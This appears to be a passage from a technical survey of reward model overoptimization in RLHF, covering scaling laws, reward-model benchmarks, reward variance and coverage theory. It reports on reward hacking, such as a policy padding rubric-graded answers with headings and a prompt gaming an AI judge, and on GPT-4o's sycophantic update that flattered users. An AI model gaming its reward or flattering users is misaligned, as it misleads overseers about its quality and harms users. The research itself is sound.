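The formula also shows which outputs matter as n grows. At n = 1, the slope of G equals the covariance between gold reward and log u across all the reference policy's outputs, so the first few extra samples help if the reward model is broadly right about ordinary responses. With 1,000 samples, the result depends on the small fraction of outputs with the highest scores, which appear in few labelled comparisons. In the three-response example, quality peaks at four samples, and by 35 samples best-of-n returns C about half the time.

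Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward g, the expected gold reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, which would make the best number of samples easy to find. The theorem also needs g itself to have at most one turning point. If g(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, which rises, falls and rises again, the expected gold reward is 0.150 for one sample, 0.160 for two and 0.151 for ten, and then climbs back towards 0.160. Real curves may seldom look like this, but a small dip doesn't prove that the best point has passed.

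### The same curve without a separate reward model

Overoptimization also occurs with direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven penalty strengths for each. GPT-4 then judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved farther from the reference policy.

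Policies with weak penalties often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the human-labeled comparisons, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is better.

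These methods never score new outputs during training, so the policy can't learn by trial to exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues argue instead that the decline occurs because many policies fit the labelled pairs but behave differently elsewhere. Weaker models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

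More recently, developers have trained policies against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

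The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score declined much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. The policy had learned to fill its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every science answer ran to the maximum length.

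The stronger judge is an imperfect standard. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias would shift its whole curve without changing the curve's shape, but they can't rule out errors that change along with the policy. Two patterns in the criteria support their reading: the training judge was far more likely to credit a criterion that the stronger judge rejected than the reverse, and the policy got worse mainly on criteria that asked for substance. Yang and colleagues also test a remedy that randomly leaves out some criteria at each step.

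This experiment used no human comparisons in the reward, so a shortage of them can't explain the decline. A fixed set of written criteria also has gaps, and long training leads the model to exploit them. The same problem can occur without changing the model's weights. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt came to include the vocabulary that an AI judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed the judge's test rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

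### GPT-4o and the users' thumbs

A well-known case from a released product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. In May, it wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

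OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the other results. It later said this was the wrong decision.

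OpenAI didn't publish a curve of proxy and gold reward, so it isn't clear whether slightly less optimization would have avoided the problem. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from careful comparisons because they record whether a user liked an answer at the time. A policy can get them through flattery, much as OpenAI's robot got approval from its raters by only appearing to hold an object.

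## Why held-out accuracy does not settle how good the policy will be

Held-out accuracy does not reflect which pairs a reward model gets wrong or how far apart its scores are, and both affect a policy trained on those scores. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different policies. Similarly, the two probes trained on image captions had nearly equal benchmark scores but differed by six points on hallucinations. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) raised early doubts about the common practice of measuring accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, which nobody had properly validated as a predictor of policy quality.

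### A benchmark that predicts best-of-n but not reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough test of this practice. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. In the first five areas, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth area has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

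The benchmark scores track best-of-n results closely. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The table shows five of them. "Tulu data" means about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and "Skywork data" means 80,000 comparisons selected from public datasets. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

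| Reward model's starting network and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

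Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score gave the best result with best-of-16 but almost no improvement with PPO. Three of the models were deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, benchmark scores correlated at about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and −0.7 with PPO results.

The negative correlation comes from five reward models that were mismatched with the policy. Three started from a different network than the policy did, and two were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. The other nine all produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. A very low benchmark score did predict failure, since the reward model that scored lowest, at 6.1, produced a policy that scored only 38.0. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but not for ranking the decent ones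 for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues identify the mismatch but do not fully explain it. The best-of-16 responses came from the same model that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently judge the policy's initial outputs. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the reference policy. The mismatch may have harmed performance later, as training changed the outputs.

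These results show how misleading accuracy per label can be. Adding the 80,000 Skywork comparisons to the Tulu data raised the benchmark score by eight or nine points, but it raised the policy's score by only 0.1 or 0.9 points, depending on which of two reward models trained with the same recipe is the baseline. The policies trained with those two baselines differed by 0.8 points after PPO, so the extra comparisons may not have improved the policy at all.

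### An earlier attempt with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had judged accuracy more favourably. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used nine reward models to build one training set each. For each prompt, the response that the reward model scored highest was labelled as preferred and a randomly chosen one as rejected. They trained one policy on each set with DPO, then released the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

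The best of the nine policies would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four scored slightly below the model they had started from, though within the margin of error. The worst policy came from the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons best predicted these results, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest subjects predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak subject during training.

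With nine reward models and a measured correlation of 0.77, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried a dozen measures in a dozen subject areas, so some high correlations were likely to appear by chance.

The design also favours accuracy as a predictor. Each reward model only had to rank responses from the starting model, and DPO did not use the scores themselves. This setup is close to best-of-16, where Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts well. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO, which keeps sampling new outputs, may overoptimize more or need different qualities in a reward model.

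### Two equally accurate judges

In a PPO experiment, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Qwen3-14B is a general language model, and RRM-32B is specialised for judging. Their accuracy was almost the same on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human comparisons of Frick and colleagues.

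Each judge then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B. The policy received +1 when the judge preferred its response to one from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy's average score on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general ability kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B.

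Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons, which they call spurious correctness. In their illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but says it did so because the reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained by this judge could learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match the reference for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B's rate was also higher on the other two benchmarks, at 36.7% against 20.1% and 62.4% against 36.9%.

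Ordinary training rewards a judge whenever it picks the preferred response, but the proposed remedy, R-Align, rewards it only if its reasons also match the reference, as checked by another language model. The table shows how Qwen3-8B, which started with an average score of 53.9, performed after being trained with the resulting judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Correct choices with mismatched reasons | Policy's average score |
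|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 82.7% | 24.6% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on choices | 89.2% | 25.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 89.8% | 21.7% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

Training the smaller judge on choices alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and made the policy slightly worse. With R-Align, the judge's accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than with choices alone, but the policy's score was 2.1 points higher. Across the judges in the study, accuracy correlated with the policy's score at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs with both the right choice and matching reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

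Those last figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the study trained policies with only about seven judges and the collapse under RRM-32B could account for much of the correlation. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, usually after seeing which response was preferred, so the measure partly reflects how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's. The study did find good agreement between Gemini's verdicts and people's on 53 examples. A judge's written explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but here it did help predict what the policy would learn.

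### Why the spread of scores matters

Even a reward model that makes no mistakes can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with two definitions. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Reward variance measures how widely the scores are spread over the responses that the policy itself produces to a prompt:

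Var(r) = average of (r(y) − r̄)²,

where y is a response drawn from the policy and r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them.

Reinforcement learning compares each response's score with the average. In the simplest case, every response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability. One training step with step size η changes the logit of response y by

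η · π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

where π(y) is the response's current probability. If all the responses a policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score, the term in brackets is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose there are four possible responses to a prompt, two reward models and two policies.

| Response | Quality | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model | Strong policy | Weak policy |
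|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 40% | 25% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 40% | 25% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

The accurate reward model orders all six pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one reverses B, C and D and so orders only three correctly, which is no better than guessing. Both use the full range from 0 to 1.

The strong policy has an average quality of 0.60 and never produces D. The accurate reward model gives the responses it does produce almost identical scores, with a variance of 0.0002, and one step on those scores with η = 1 raises quality by only 0.0009. The inaccurate reward model scores A far above B and C, so its scores have a variance of 0.146, and one step raises quality by 0.018, about 20 times as much.

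For the weak policy, which produces D half the time, the order reverses. The accurate reward model now has a large variance because it separates D from B and C, and one step raises average quality from 0.25 to 0.295. The inaccurate reward model scores D above B and C, so one step lowers average quality to 0.242. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and no single leaderboard can identify the best one for every policy.

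Multiplying the accurate reward model's scores by a constant would help the strong policy but would not solve the problem in general. It would also widen the gap between D and the other responses, making training less stable on other prompts or with other policies. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, which should offset part of the effect, but Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications hold with GRPO too.

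"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Best-of-n, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

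To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of five learned reward models and with a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had squeezed close together. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, partly accounts for the negative figure. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

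Early in training, some learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In the example, too, one step of training on the true qualities would improve the strong policy by 0.013, less than the 0.018 from the inaccurate reward model. With longer training, though, the policies trained on learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and their gold reward could fall. High variance also speeds up learning in the wrong direction. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in gold reward.

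The inaccurate reward model leads to a better policy than the true qualities do because it underrates B, a common but mediocre response that would otherwise keep much of the policy's probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that mediocre responses can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, so underrating them can help. Other errors do little harm, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces, or a wrong score that stays below the policy's average reward.

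They used this to design a more lenient accuracy measure, which ignores a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted gains in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4. Adjusting accuracy for the policy therefore seems to capture only part of what determines how much the policy improves.

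### Forecasting what a new reward model will do

Developers often edit a reward model because a policy has learned something undesirable, such as excessive formatting, and then have to run the training again to see whether the edit helped. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict the result from the policy's current outputs. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them with the old and new reward models, and calculate

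forecast change in a feature = κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score).

The covariance is calculated among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, and κ converts that average into an amount of change. Suppose two responses to a prompt have no headers and two have ten, and the new reward model lowers the score of the last two by 0.5. The covariance is −1.25, so the forecast is fewer headers. The method works because when a response's score rises relative to the alternatives, training makes that response more common, and its features become more common too.

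Wang and colleagues built an unedited control and eight edited reward models that gave more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They finalized all their forecasts, then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps.

The researchers excluded two edits from the main analysis, as their plan required, because those edits made the responses too long. For the other six, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for a method based on how much the score drops when a feature is deleted. The researchers fitted κ to the results, so the 82% reflects how well the method predicted the pattern of changes more than their absolute size.

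In a stricter test, the researchers used values of κ from the earlier runs and replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The method predicted all seven consistent changes and explained 66% of the variation. Formatting and length increased under all the new reward models, even though gold reward also improved.

Forecasts of gold reward did not stay accurate for as long. The same calculation can predict the gap between proxy and gold reward if a stronger judge is available to score the samples. Its ranking of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the actual ranking itself had reversed by then. Replacing the reward model with one trained on more comparisons didn't cause a reversal.

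The reversal seems related to how far the policy moves, since policies moved farthest after edits that reduced the reward for headers. A forecast based on current outputs becomes less useful as those outputs change, so the researchers recommend recalculating it during training. They tested only one small policy and one family of reward models, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

### What to measure during training

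No test before training reliably predicts how good the policy will be, so developers also have to check it as it changes. The most direct check is to collect new human comparisons, for example between responses from the current policy and responses from an earlier checkpoint. About 100 comparisons give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and about 1,100 give a margin of three, so a small number can reveal a collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

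The same comparisons can test the reward model. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person will choose the current policy's response. If the predictions average 73% but people choose that response only 55% of the time, the reward model overstates the improvement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends evaluating both the reward model and the policy, and notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons from deployed models and retrained on them about once a week.

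Developers can watch for some warning signs without labels by tracking the KL divergence, the spread of rewards and the length of responses at every step. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward partly by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Longer answers can be better, so a change in length is a reason to look at the outputs but does not prove there is a problem.

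A second reward model can score every output without further human work. Bai and colleagues used one in their split-data test, where a growing gap between the two scores was a sign of overoptimization. Splitting a fixed set of comparisons in half leaves each model with half the data, which would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points at the rate measured on Reddit summaries. Comparing the scores would also miss errors that both models share. Using different raters and a different starting network for the second model would make such errors less likely, but only new human comparisons can show whether people agree with either score.

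## How much optimization a given number of comparisons can support

New comparisons cost money, so a team needs to know how far it can optimize a policy with the ones it has before collecting more. That depends on what the team expects to get from its labels.

### Accuracy, gain and reach

"Label efficiency" has at least three meanings. Accuracy is the reward model's held-out accuracy after training on a given number of labels. Gain is the largest rise in gold reward that a policy can achieve against that reward model, if optimization stops at the best point. Reach is how far the policy can move, measured as KL divergence in nats, before gold reward starts to fall. A team that cares about reach wants to know how many comparisons it needs to keep gold reward from falling before a given KL divergence.

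Studies often report only how many fewer comparisons a method needs to reach a given accuracy, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* did for its better-chosen pairs. The same reduction may not hold for gain or reach.

Suppose a reference policy gives four kinds of answer. Weak answers (49%) have a quality of 0.4, and decent ones (49%) have a quality of 0.6. Excellent answers (1%) have a quality of 1. Fakes (1%) have the detail and tone of excellent answers but are wrong, and their quality is 0. The average quality is 0.5.

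Three teams each collect 1,000 comparisons. Team 1 compares weak answers with decent ones. Its reward model learns to favour detail, and scores weak answers 0, decent ones 1, and both excellent answers and fakes 2. Team 2 compares decent answers with excellent ones and with fakes. Its reward model ranks those three kinds correctly but gives weak answers the same score as decent ones. Team 3 compares decent answers only with fakes, so its reward model gives fakes a low score and all other answers the same higher score. The table shows the results. Accuracy is measured on pairs of answers from the reference policy, where the two answers are of different kinds, and ties count as half right.

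| | Accuracy | Largest gain in quality | KL divergence at which quality starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 96% | 0.06 | 0.6 nats |
| Team 2 | 54% | 0.50 | never |
| Team 3 | 52% | 0.005 | never |

Team 1's reward model is much more accurate on the test set, because 92% of the test pairs compare a weak answer with a decent one. But it can't tell excellent answers from fakes, so heavy optimization produces equal amounts of both, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time optimization reaches 3.9 nats. Team 2's labels support a gain eight times as large, although its reward model is barely better than chance on ordinary pairs.

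The team with more reach can also have less gain. Team 3's labels barely improve the policy, since they only steer it away from fakes. But no amount of optimization against Team 3's reward model lowers quality, so Team 3 has more reach than Team 1, even though its gain is a twelfth of Team 1's.

### A limit on the gain from M comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no regular formula for how the peak in gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain is of the order of

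√min(log M, K).

The derivation uses a simplified model of the problem. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap. It stands in for how well labels from one prompt help with another. People compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or future prompts. The reference policy does not use reward, so its average reward is μ, and the gain is the amount by which an informed policy exceeds μ.

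One limit comes from the KL budget and holds however good the labels are. A standard inequality states that for any policy K nats from the reference policy, and any positive number t,

t · gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t·(R − μ)) under the reference policy),

where R is the gold reward of the chosen response. Because R is normally distributed under the reference policy, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

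gain ≤ σ√(2K).

A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most four. This matches what Gao and colleagues measured early in optimization, when gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The other limit comes from the labels and holds however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. Only a fraction p of the labelled responses suit a new prompt, which leaves at most 2pM candidates on average, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of them. The same kind of calculation, applied to the largest of that many normal variables, gives

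gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm appears because very good responses are rare. Labels can identify an outstanding response only if it has been sampled, and it takes about 44 random draws, on average, to find a response two standard deviations above the mean, 740 to find one three above, and 32,000 to find one four above.

The lower of the two limits applies. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the label limit is 3.3 standard deviations. The KL limit reaches that value at 5.3 nats, so moving the policy farther cannot raise the bound.

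Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and have people compare every pair, so 80,000 comparisons would rank 400 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of the ranked responses that suit it, as large as the KL budget allows, and picks the best. When both budgets are large, this achieves a gain of about

σ√(2 min(K, log(p√M))).

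Since log √M is half of log M, the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random mistakes in the labels lower the gain but don't change how it grows, because each response takes part in many comparisons, so its share of wins becomes a reliable measure of its quality.

### How far to optimize as the dataset grows

The two limits suggest that K should grow as log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by 2.3 nats, and with twice as many, by 0.7. In best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, the number of samples can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. This rule does not give a starting value for K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

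According to Aouad and colleagues, a smaller K wastes some of the labels' value and a larger one risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports the first claim better than the second. In their construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the labels, so its average always equals the average gold reward and extra optimization is harmless. The formula therefore shows where more KL stops being useful. Whether gold reward then falls, and how quickly, depends on errors that this ideal proxy doesn't have. Of the three meanings, the law describes gain and provides little information about reach.

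It implies that additional labels quickly become less useful. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the label limit by √(log 300,000 / log 600), or about 1.4. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power, so a team with 600 comparisons would need 130 billion. When there is less overlap, adding labels to a small set raises the limit by a larger factor. With p = 1%, the limit rises by a factor of about 1.8 over the same range, because 600 comparisons then leave only about 12 labelled candidates for a prompt.

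### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The team tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and had the gold model judge 300 separate pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

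They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for various n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They then fitted four formulas, each with an adjustable starting level and slope, to the results from ten datasets of different sizes. The table gives the fits for the smallest proxy. The last column, calculated from the formulas alone, gives the number of comparisons needed for half of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

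| Gain grows with | Variation explained (R²) | Comparisons for half the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 10,300 |
| log M | 0.990 | 13,400 |
| √M | 0.803 | 81,900 |
| M | 0.571 | 150,300 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, because most of the benefit came early and the last 200,000 comparisons added little. They don't establish that growth follows √log M rather than log M, since the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test could not separate them, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The √log M curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

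Whether the gain follows √log M or log M, where M is the number of comparisons, matters mainly for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 did under √log M, and 74% as much under log M. The starting level was a free parameter in the fit, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction that the limit rises by a factor of 1.4.

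The law also held under two other changes. The researchers drew a second set of labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, and √log M still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy. They also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses as the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective would, and got nearly the same fits.

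However, no policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Tilting can only reweight the 8,192 responses sampled from the reference policy, so it can't move more than 9 nats from that policy. The summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved much farther.

The researchers also used the gold reward to pick the best n. A team without a gold model would have to guess when to stop or pay people to check, so it would usually gain less than reported. The formulas describe the height of each peak, but the researchers fitted none to its position, so the rule that K should grow like log(pM) remains mostly theoretical.

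The number of prompts and the number of training steps both grew with M in the experiment, so the effect of M alone is unclear. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The greater variety of prompts may explain much of the improvement, and 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts might have done much better than 600 from two. The reward models trained in a single pass on batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same comparisons didn't help, but their test doesn't cover a model that has had only one update.

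The theory and the experiment also differ in how labels help with a new prompt. In the theory, a policy benefits only by reusing a response that people have already compared, whereas in the experiment every test prompt and nearly every test response was new, so the reward model had to generalize through its shared weights. The parameter p represents this ability to generalize in the theory, but the researchers didn't measure it. Gold rewards on the four prompts they examined also weren't quite normally distributed, with fewer outstanding responses than a normal curve would predict. The agreement with √log M is therefore useful evidence about the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of it.

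Human labels could change the constants. The law also assumes that people choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that use earlier labels to choose later pairs.

### What the comparisons cover

The square-root-log law treats all comparisons as interchangeable, which was not true of the three teams' labels. An older line of theory asks which responses people compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of m known features of a response, as if training adjusted only the reward model's final layer. They bound the shortfall, meaning how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. With high probability, a cautious method, which allows for uncertainty in the weights, keeps the shortfall below

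constant × √(m / M) × (coverage term).

The coverage term is small if people often compared responses that differ in the ways that matter for the best policy. With a single feature, it is the distance between the best policy's responses and a common baseline response, divided by the typical difference within a compared pair. Suppose the feature is length, the best responses are 200 words longer than the baseline, and compared pairs typically differ by 50 words. The coverage term is then 4, but it would be 1 if the pairs typically differed by 200 words. Since M appears under a square root, pairs that differ by 50 words require 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

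Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The constant can be very large because it grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When a rater almost always prefers one response, their choices give little information about how much better that response is.

### Why a plain fit can fail

The bound applies to a cautious method because a policy trained on an ordinary fit can fail even when people have made a very large number of comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a true reward of 0. People compare A with B thousands of times but compare A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fit that makes the observed choices most probable gives C the highest score the model allows, because C has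 never lost. A policy that picks the top-scoring response then picks C and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, no matter how many more times people compare A with B. The error would hardly show up in a held-out test, because almost every test pair would compare A with B.

A cautious method scores each response near the low end of what the data allow. One win is weak evidence, because it would happen 5% of the time even if C were 2.9 points worse than A. The cautious score for C therefore stays below the score for A, and the policy picks A. For a case with four responses, Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy from the ordinary fit has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons M, while the cautious policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

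In a real dataset, the number of comparisons involving any one kind of response grows with M, but a language model can produce so many kinds that some will always have appeared only once or never. Optimization searches among those rare or unseen kinds for high scores. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call the failure to account for uncertainty about the reward a major caveat of the standard pipeline.

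Methods also differ in how much coverage they need. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains that guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could produce, including bad ones. The cautious alternative it proposes needs good coverage only of the best policy. This is a much weaker requirement, since a team can try to collect examples of good answers but can't collect examples of every possible bad one. The number of comparisons its guarantee requires still grows with the number of prompts and with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is useless for planning how many comparisons to collect for a language model.

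### Calculating a coverage coefficient

A more general measure of coverage doesn't require the reward to be a sum of known features. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define a coverage coefficient, written here as c. For a single prompt, with comparisons drawn from the reference policy,

c² = average of (π(y) / π₀(y))²,

where the average is over responses from the reference policy π₀, and π is the optimized policy. If the policy hasn't moved, every ratio is 1 and so is c. The coefficient grows when the policy favours responses that were rare among the labelled ones.

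Their bound is

error in the optimized policy's average reward ≤ c × (typical error on the labelled distribution),

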